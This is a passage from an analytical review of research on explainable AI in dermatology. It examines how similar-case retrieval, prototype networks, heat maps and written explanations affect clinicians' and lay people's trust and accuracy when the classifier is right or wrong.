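Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, report the same survey, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. They add that experts gained confidence from detailed technical explanations and laypeople from simpler visual ones. But everyone in the survey they describe saw the same kind of explanation, so its results can't support that conclusion.

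### A tool for measuring trust lesion by lesion

*SkinSplain* (Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that 80% of papers introducing an explanation method include no user study. The paper presents a web tool designed to make such studies easier. The user picks an ISIC image and can blur it, rotate it or change its brightness. The tool then gives a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembles the training data, a heat map, and two similar cases. The user moves a slider to show how much they trust the prediction.

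The two cases are the most similar melanoma and the most similar benign lesion in the training data. The display always contains one of each, so the user can't find the answer by counting labels, as the Zurich readers could, and has to judge which image is the better match.

In *SkinSplain*, Katzke and colleagues announced a preregistered study of laypeople but reported no participants or results, so the paper offers a method for studying trust but no evidence about it yet. The method's most useful feature is a separate trust rating for each image, which researchers can compare with the classifier's performance.

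### Clinicians shown written reasons and marked regions

Showing similar cases is one way to explain a diagnosis. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers that used explanations in AI tools for skin cancer. Seventeen used images as explanations, and eight used written concepts familiar to dermatologists.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues present a system that looks for features on a list approved by dermatologists, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It then names the features it found and outlines the regions that most influenced their detection.

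The 116 clinicians who finished the study included 82 board-certified dermatologists and 33 residents. They diagnosed the same 15 images in each of the three phases shown in the table, at least two weeks apart. In the last two phases, they also rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 10.

| | Clinician alone | With AI diagnosis | With AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
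| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | (not compared here) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's decision (1 to 10) | (no AI) | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation increased trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%. Both increases were statistically significant, but the percentages make them look larger than they were. The average ratings each rose by about a quarter of a point, or 3.5%.

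The discrepancy probably arises because Chanda and colleagues calculated a percentage change for each image and then averaged the percentages. A rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%, while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%. One of each would average out to a 25% increase in trust, although the average rating hadn't changed.

Accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Clinicians who used dermoscopy more often gained slightly more from the explanation, perhaps because they already knew its terms. Some of the rise in confidence could have come from clinicians seeing the lesions for the third time.

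*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested the same kind of explanation in a later eye-tracking experiment and did find a gain in accuracy. The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with AI that gave none, or roughly half an image out of 16. Explanations of this kind may therefore improve accuracy slightly, but neither experiment tested explanations based on similar cases or prototypes.

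### Why matching reasons are weak evidence

Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trust a system more when it gives the same reasons they would. In the first phase, the clinicians had chosen features from the same list to explain their own diagnoses. The overlap between a clinician's features and the system's is twice the number in common, divided by the number the clinician chose plus the number the system chose. If each chose two features for the hypothetical patient's calf lesion and only "grey patterns" was in both sets, the overlap would be 2 / 4, or 0.5.

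Among lesions on which the clinician and the AI agreed, trust rose slightly with overlap (a correlation of 0.087, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one). The correlation was weak even when both diagnosed melanoma (0.23), and it was negative when both diagnosed a naevus (−0.10). Chanda and colleagues attribute the naevus result to a label called "melanoma simulator", which the AI often gave as its reason and many clinicians rejected.

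Shared reasons are good evidence for a diagnosis only if they are much more common when the diagnosis is right than when it is wrong, though it is natural to trust a colleague who notices the same things. In an invented example, a clinician and a system agree on 100 lesions and are right about 90 of them. Their reasons match for 54 of the 90 correct diagnoses and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Diagnoses with matching reasons are therefore right 54 times out of 59, or 92% of the time, hardly better than the 90% for agreement alone.

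Clinicians and the system could well give the same reasons for many of the errors they share. Both may mistake a benign lesion for melanoma because it has a grey area and irregular lines. Chanda and colleagues' system also learned its features from dermatologists' annotations, so it may have learned some of their mistakes. Its agreement with a clinician is therefore less convincing than agreement between two independent observers.

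The clinicians' own reasons also varied a great deal. The reasons two clinicians gave for the same lesion had an average overlap of 0.28, about the same as the 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. A system could therefore give sound reasons that one dermatologist shares and another does not, and their trust in it would differ regardless of its accuracy.

Clinicians can make the same mistake with prototypes. A dermatologist who has already noticed the blue-grey edge of the calf lesion will probably be reassured when the network outlines it and shows a similar patch. A written explanation at least lists which features the system reports, but a prototype leaves the dermatologist to supply the reason, and they will naturally use the one they already had in mind.

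### A radiologist's view of prototypes

The nearest available expert assessment of prototypes comes from breast imaging. In *On the applicability of prototypical part learning in medical images*, Carloni, Berti and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet to classify breast masses on mammograms as benign or malignant. An experienced radiologist judged the quality of the prototypes, whether their matches in new images were clinically valid, and whether the overall explanations were relevant (Carloni, 2025, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*).

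The radiologist found the explanations very intuitive and was highly satisfied with them. But the model had an AUC of only 0.719 and a recall of 0.769, so it missed almost a quarter of the positive cases. Carloni and Berti's team acknowledge that this is not good enough for clinical use. An expert can therefore like the explanations of a model that is too inaccurate to use, so a high satisfaction rating should not count as evidence of accuracy.

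Carloni concludes that prototype explanations match a radiologist's viewpoint, but one radiologist's view doesn't show how widely others would agree. The result may also not carry over to dermatology, because the study used mammograms, which are greyscale, and many of the signs in dermoscopy are colours.

### Products that show similar images

Clinicians can already buy image retrieval as Visual Search, part of MetaOptima Technology's DermEngine software. When a doctor submits a photograph of a lesion, the program returns the most similar images from a labelled database. According to DermEngine's help page, the labels come from pathology after excision or, for certain benign lesions, from the company's own experts. DermEngine's *Visual Search 2.0* describes an update that marks each image as a pathology or clinical diagnosis, so the doctor can see how firm each label is.

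According to DermEngine's *Visual Search Feature*, the program also displays the leading diagnoses and a risk of malignancy, which it derives from the 20 most similar images. If 6 of the 20 were malignant, the displayed risk would presumably be 30%. As with any estimate based on similar images, this figure depends on the mix of lesions in the database, as the company acknowledges. A doctor who read the 30% as the patient's own risk could therefore be badly misled.

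MetaOptima describes Visual Search as an educational resource and states that it is not a diagnostic tool. But it also calls the program decision support, and a doctor who sees a risk of malignancy beside a patient's lesion is likely to use it that way. In DermEngine's *Visual Search 3.0 (United States)*, the company refers to tens of thousands of images with confirmed diagnoses. A blog post, DermEngine's *Visual Search*, claims that the system has learned to give skin colour little importance when it selects images. The post illustrates this with one set of results, mostly round dark moles that resemble each other. To support the claim, the company would need to test retrieval separately on lighter and darker skin.

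DermEngine's FAQ cites two papers from 2018 as scientific evidence. One is the archive test by Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues, which involved no users and did not include Visual Search. The other, judging by its title, is about classifying lesions from several kinds of data. Neither appears to study doctors using the product.

VisualDx sells a tool called DermExpert. The company's *AI Image Search Providing Contextual Information for a Variety of Skin Conditions* quotes a doctor who photographs a lesion, answers a few questions and receives a list of possible diagnoses. That sounds closer to an atlas organised by diagnosis than to a search for the most similar patients. The testimonial is weak evidence, since a company will choose a satisfied customer to quote. The company also states that 28.5% of its images show the three darkest Fitzpatrick skin types. This matters for patients with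 dark skin, but it doesn't measure doctors' accuracy.

A brief search found no field study of how either product affects diagnoses or excisions, though one may exist. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI system with dermatologists in German hospitals, but did not examine explanations or how the system affected dermatologists' decisions. It cites Chanda and colleagues' findings on trust and confidence as promoting the use of explainable AI in care.

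A field study of Visual Search could introduce it at some clinics first and others later, in random order. Researchers would count how many benign lesions doctors removed for each melanoma, and follow the patients whose lesions the doctors did not remove. The software could also record how often doctors opened the similar images, which would show whether they lose interest as quickly as the online readers did in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment.

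### What a trust rating measures

These studies asked people to rate different things. Sadeghi's students rated search results in general, Metta's participants rated their confidence in a classifier's diagnosis, and Chanda's clinicians rated both the AI's decision and their own. A clinician who was sure the AI was wrong could report high confidence in their own diagnosis and low trust in the AI's for the same lesion, so higher confidence doesn't always mean more trust in the system.

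An average also doesn't show whether people trusted the correct answers. Katzke and colleagues use the term *trust calibration* for the match between a user's trust and the system's actual abilities. The invented figures below are for a system that diagnoses 80 out of 100 lesions correctly.

| Explanation | Trust when the system is right | Trust when it is wrong | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
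| None | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Six attractive pictures that fit any diagnosis | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Comparisons that look poor when the system is wrong | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Clinicians would be better off with the comparisons in the bottom row, which slightly lower average trust, because they would then rate good advice differently from bad. A survey that reported only the last column would make the attractive pictures look better. Researchers can calculate the two middle columns whenever they know each lesion's true diagnosis, as they do for nearly every image in these studies.

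Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that trust ratings depend partly on whether the system agrees with the clinician. Average trust was 7.55 when the clinician's final diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.80 when it didn't. This is unsurprising, since few people trust a decision they have just rejected, but it means a clinician who wrongly overruled the AI would usually have given a correct diagnosis a low trust rating.

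By contrast, the AI's certainty made no difference to clinicians' trust. In the last phase, the screen showed whether the AI had found strong evidence for a feature or only some. Chanda and colleagues had adjusted the underlying scores to reflect how often the AI was right, so its weaker findings should have been less reliable. Average trust was 6.95 when the AI was certain and 6.96 when it was not.

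## What clinicians do when the system is wrong

The Zurich study showed its readers very few system errors, so it is weak evidence of whether clinicians notice them. Trust ratings can't settle this either, since a person may claim to distrust a system and still follow it. Two larger experiments measured how wrong advice affected people's accuracy. Only one included similar cases, and its clinicians mostly diagnosed rashes.

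### Probabilities switched to a wrong diagnosis

Tschandl and colleagues tested faulty advice on 155 readers, who first diagnosed lesions alone and then saw the network's probabilities for the seven diagnoses. With normal advice, the median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points. To create faulty advice, the researchers switched the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis whenever the network favoured the right one. The median reader was then 6.3 points less accurate than without help. Faulty advice misled readers at every level of experience, although only 14 had more than ten years.

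The readers' accuracy fell by about 6 points, so they still rejected most of the bad advice. Had they followed all of it, they would have got almost nothing right. Unaided readers in the main experiment were right about 64% of the time. If that also held for these 155 readers, they lost roughly one in ten of their correct answers. Clinicians might do worse with a system's natural errors, because a random wrong diagnosis is often easy to dismiss. For example, mistaking a melanoma for a naevus is a more believable error than mistaking it for a dermatofibroma.

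In the main experiment, the least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the advice, compared with 14.7% for experts. When experts disagreed with the network's first choice, they changed their diagnosis 29.8% of the time if they were confident and 53.9% if they were not. Confidence was judged by how quickly they had answered. The least experienced readers tended to accept contrary advice even when confident.

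These readers saw probabilities but no similar cases, so we can only infer how the results apply to case comparisons. Clinicians would presumably also follow some wrong labels printed under retrieved images, because the labels are the same kind of advice. It is harder to guess whether the images themselves would expose the error or make it more convincing. Tschandl and colleagues left open whether explanations reduce the risk.

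### Four ways to present a prediction

The most direct evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared similar-image retrieval with three other ways to present a prediction. The researchers, from MIT, Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere, are not the team that developed DermINO. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed figures below are from the preprint.

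In the first experiment, 623 lay people each classified 12 ordinary photographs, not dermoscopic images, as melanoma or naevus. The AI was wrong about two of the 12.

The 153 primary care physicians in the second had a harder task. They also saw 12 photographs each, but had to name up to three possible diagnoses in their own words. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that can look like a rash. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

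The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the AI's predictions with either a confidence score or one kind of explanation: a heat map, three similar images, or a short text from the language model GPT-4V. They also randomized whether the participant diagnosed each photograph before or after seeing the AI's advice.

The three similar images always had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so their labels could never contradict it. If the AI classified a melanoma as a naevus, the participant saw three naevi, though these could look like a poor match for the lesion.

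| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all images | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

With the AI's help, lay people's overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from mistaking fewer naevi for melanomas. Their accuracy on naevi rose by 11.1 points, while their accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, a change that could easily be chance.

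Lay people who saw similar images gained 10.9 points when the AI was right and lost 17.0 when it was wrong. They gained overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the sizes of the gain and loss stayed the same, they would cancel out when the AI was right about 61% of the time. This estimate is rough because people might follow a less accurate system less often.

Compared with showing the AI's prediction alone, adding similar images raised accuracy by 2.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.4 points when the AI was wrong. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, the images made people slightly more likely to follow the AI but no better at judging when it was right.

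The language model's text had the largest effect in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people easily accept a fluent story but have to work to compare similar images, so they propose similar images as a safer explanation for the public. Their results give this little support, because lay people lost slightly more with similar images than with heat maps or the prediction alone.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. Lay people resisted wrong advice no better when the dermatologists had rated the similar images as poor. If anything they did worse, though this too could be chance. If they had been judging the resemblance, poor matches should have made them more sceptical.

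### Whether physicians resisted the errors

Without help, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians caught the AI's mistakes.

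This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the physicians got very few of these cases right even without the AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Suppose the AI is wrong about 100 photographs, and a physician working alone would be right about 12 of them. If the physician kept those 12 right answers but adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis for 60 of the other 88, accuracy would still be 12%, the same as if the physician had ignored the AI. The lay people had only two diagnoses to choose from, so they were right whenever they rejected a wrong prediction. To test physicians properly, researchers would need to count how often a physician's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

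The numbers are also small. Only participants who diagnosed before seeing the advice had an unaided answer to compare with their aided one. If the groups were equal in size, about 19 of these physicians saw each kind of explanation, and each physician saw two or three wrong predictions. Those shown similar images would have made fewer than 50 diagnoses after seeing wrong advice, and their unaided answer would have been right in perhaps five or six of those cases. The experiment therefore can't show whether similar images help physicians catch errors.

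HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The averages support this, but the difference between showing the prediction alone and showing similar images could be due to chance (p = 0.47). Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested written and visual explanations and found that 34 of 76 dermatologists did better with them than with the AI's diagnosis alone, 22 did the same and 20 did worse. Each dermatologist diagnosed only 16 images, so some of that variation is noise.

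### Expertise and deference

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only on images the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, deference was 6.7 points more common among students than among physicians. It was also more common among people who knew less about skin disease. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the study, describes expertise as a firewall against bad advice.

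However, the definition mixes deference with ability. Someone who never looked at the AI's advice and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing both of two images that the AI got wrong, and so of being classed as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that lay people classed as deferential were less accurate unaided (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others), because less accurate people are more likely to miss both images even if they ignore the advice.

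Less experienced people probably still defer more, because the readers in Tschandl and colleagues' study showed the same pattern on a more direct measure, how often they changed their diagnosis. This is a problem for any clinic that buys such a system, because the clinicians who benefit most from its advice are probably also the least able to recognise when it is wrong.

### Results by skin tone

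Half of the photographs in both experiments showed darker skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI), and the researchers had trained the AI to perform about equally well on lighter and darker skin. Lay people were 3.3 points less accurate on darker skin without the AI's help and 1.7 points less accurate with it. For physicians, the gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.9.

These reductions are encouraging but uncertain, because the change in the gap was not statistically significant for either group. The results also combine all four kinds of explanation, so they don't show what similar images contributed.

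A less accurate system might widen the gap in physicians' accuracy across skin tones. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which this gap grew when physicians used an AI that was right only 47% of the time. A retrieval system with few images of dark skin in its archive would be a particular concern, since it would probably make more errors on patients with dark skin.

### Prototypes and wrong predictions

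None of these experiments used a prototype network. In HIVE (2022), which also compared people's judgements of similarity with the models', Kim and colleagues tested the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with two heat-map methods. They asked whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones by looking at the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For the prototype networks, they also rated how well each prototype matched the marked part of the photograph. In a second task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct answer. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

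Participants tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong, and they struggled to pick out the right answer in the second task. A prototype network can therefore produce plausible matches for wrong answers as well as right ones.

The participants in HIVE were lay people recruited online, and the prototype networks classified birds. A dermatologist knows which features matter in a lesion and might spot a bad match that a layperson would accept, but can also think of a medical reason for a weak resemblance, which a layperson can't. HIVE's results are a good reason to test prototype networks with clinicians and include wrong predictions, but we can't use them to predict how clinicians would respond.

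### Six naevi beside a melanoma

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to discount evidence against it. Case comparisons are especially prone to it because a large archive contains a reasonable match for almost any diagnosis.

Suppose a patient's calf lesion is a melanoma, but the classifier labels it a naevus and displays the six most similar naevi. HAM10000 has 6,705 images of naevi. Even if a dermatologist would accept only one in 200 of them as a good match, that leaves about 34, so all six on the screen could look convincing.

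If the dermatologist would accept one in ten of the archive's 1,113 melanomas as an equally good match, about 111 melanomas resemble the lesion, compared with 34 naevi. A good match chosen at random would be a melanoma 77% of the time, but the display shows none of the melanomas.

The patient's risk is lower than 77%, because melanomas are much rarer in a clinic than in the archive. Baldi and colleagues found a rate of one in 218 in screening. At that rate, a lesion like this one would have about an 8% chance (one in 12) of being a melanoma, if good matches were still 20 times as common among melanomas as among naevi. Doctors already perform about ten biopsies or excisions for each melanoma they find, so many would want to remove this lesion, although the six naevi would suggest leaving it alone.

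A clinician who had noticed the blue-grey edge might look for something similar in the six naevi, find a greyish patch in one, and conclude that naevi can have such edges. That is true, but the clinician needs to know how much more often melanomas have them. The clinician might also read the six matching labels as a unanimous vote. A system that retrieves images only from the predicted class would show six naevi whether the classifier's confidence was 99% or 51%, so the matching labels add no evidence for the diagnosis.

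A search of the whole archive is less one-sided. With the enhanced retrieval that Gassner and colleagues tested, an average of 69% of the six images closest to a melanoma were also melanomas. If all six images retrieved for a lesion are naevi, that is therefore some evidence that the lesion is a naevus, unless the search matched the photographs on a shortcut such as a colour chart. But a clinician who already believes the lesion is a naevus might still ignore two melanomas among the six and study the other four.

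Synthetic images can also support a wrong diagnosis, as they seemed to in the one case the system misdiagnosed in the survey by Metta and colleagues. An attacker could create such misleading images deliberately, but an ordinary error by the system can also produce them.

### Showing cases from the competing diagnoses

The obvious remedy is to show the most similar melanomas as well as the most similar naevi. For the calf lesion, the screen might show three of each, and the clinician could judge which group fits better. This comparison could give the clinician a reason to doubt the prediction, which a display of six naevi could not.

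The little evidence available is discouraging. Tschandl and colleagues' online display included every diagnosis and did not improve accuracy, though its 28 small pictures would be much harder to compare than two groups of three. *SkinSplain* uses the simplest version, one melanoma and one benign lesion, but has no published results from users. Participants in the survey by Metta and colleagues also saw counter-exemplars but still gained confidence in the wrong diagnosis.

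This safeguard could also cause false alarms. If most melanomas have convincing look-alikes among the naevi, many harmless naevi will have look-alikes among the melanomas. A clinician who is shown a melanoma beside every mole may remove more moles, so a trial would have to count needless excisions as well as missed melanomas.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the system give clinicians a short explanation in routine cases and show similar cases or conflicting features only when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. This would save time, but the extra evidence would not appear when the clinician and the AI made the same mistake.

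### Asking for the clinician's diagnosis first

A system can also withhold its advice until the clinician has entered a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues call their results clear evidence for this approach, and Columbia DBMI says clinicians deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

The preprint's statistics are less clear. When the AI's advice came first, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people, and 19.0 points higher among physicians who read the language model's text, than when it came second. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. For physicians who saw similar images, the adjusted difference was 9.0 points, which could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders.

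Diagnosing first also doesn't prevent the harm from faulty advice. All the readers in the study by Tschandl and colleagues diagnosed first, and faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. The lay people's losses of 15 to 21 points in the table above must also come from participants who diagnosed first, because only they gave an unaided answer to compare with the aided one.

The approach may still be worth using because it records what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. Xu and colleagues suggest that the system could request a second human opinion when its advice substantially changes the first assessment. For example, if the clinician entered "melanoma" for the calf lesion and switched to "naevus" after seeing six naevi, a colleague could look at the photograph before the patient went home.

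A clinician who makes a diagnosis before seeing the system's can catch an error only if that first diagnosis was right. If a clinician and a system each missed 20 of 100 melanomas, and their errors were unrelated, they would miss only about four of the same melanomas. In practice the number would be higher, because people and networks tend to misclassify the same images.

*Beyond AI advice* reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. If software combined the two diagnoses, the clinician would not need to see the AI's advice before answering, so the advice could not mislead them. Similar cases would then have a smaller role, perhaps in settling disagreements.

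### Letting the clinician refine the search

A clinician who doubted the six naevi could use a refinement tool to mark the blue-grey edge and search for other lesions with the same feature. If most of the new results were melanomas, the error would be much easier to see.

Tschandl and colleagues cite pathology research in which tools of this kind improved users' experience of image retrieval and increased their trust in it. Neither result shows that users caught more errors. It is also unclear whether dermatologists would use the tools, because the online readers quickly lost interest in the retrieved images.

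Refinement could make confirmation bias worse. A clinician who believed the lesion was a naevus could mark its regular network instead of the blue-grey edge and get a screen full of naevi. With enough searches, almost anyone could find support for their first impression. Designers could reduce this risk by making every search cover all diagnoses and showing how many of the closest results had each one. A trial should include cases where the clinician's first diagnosis is wrong as well as cases where the AI is wrong.

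### Warning that no archive case is close

Some errors occur because the archive contains nothing like the patient's lesion. Tschandl and colleagues say unfamiliar images are a likely cause of faulty advice and note that algorithms in a 2019 ISIC competition were unreliable on them. If the system warned that even its best match was poor, the clinician would know to ignore both the label and the matched pictures.

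Developers would first need a reliable way to recognise lesions whose diagnosis is missing from the archive, and the archive tests of similarity scores and of PIP-Net's ability to abstain were not encouraging. Even a fairly good warning system would often give false alarms, because these lesions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lesions have a missing diagnosis, and the system warns about 6 of those 10 and 5% of the rest. Only about one in nine of its roughly 56 warnings would be correct, and clinicians might soon start to ignore them.

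The system could show its confidence for each lesion, as Xu and colleagues recommend for the public, instead of giving a single warning. There is some evidence that clinicians would respond, since the online readers were more likely to adopt the network's first choice when it had a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. If a network's confidence is lower when it is wrong, showing that confidence should therefore reduce the harm. But the clinicians in the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues trusted the AI equally whether its confidence was high or low, perhaps because the AI described its confidence in words for each feature rather than giving a probability for each diagnosis.

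The system might show neither a warning nor a low score for the calf lesion. The archive contains dozens of similar naevi, so the system would find close matches and could be very confident in the wrong diagnosis.
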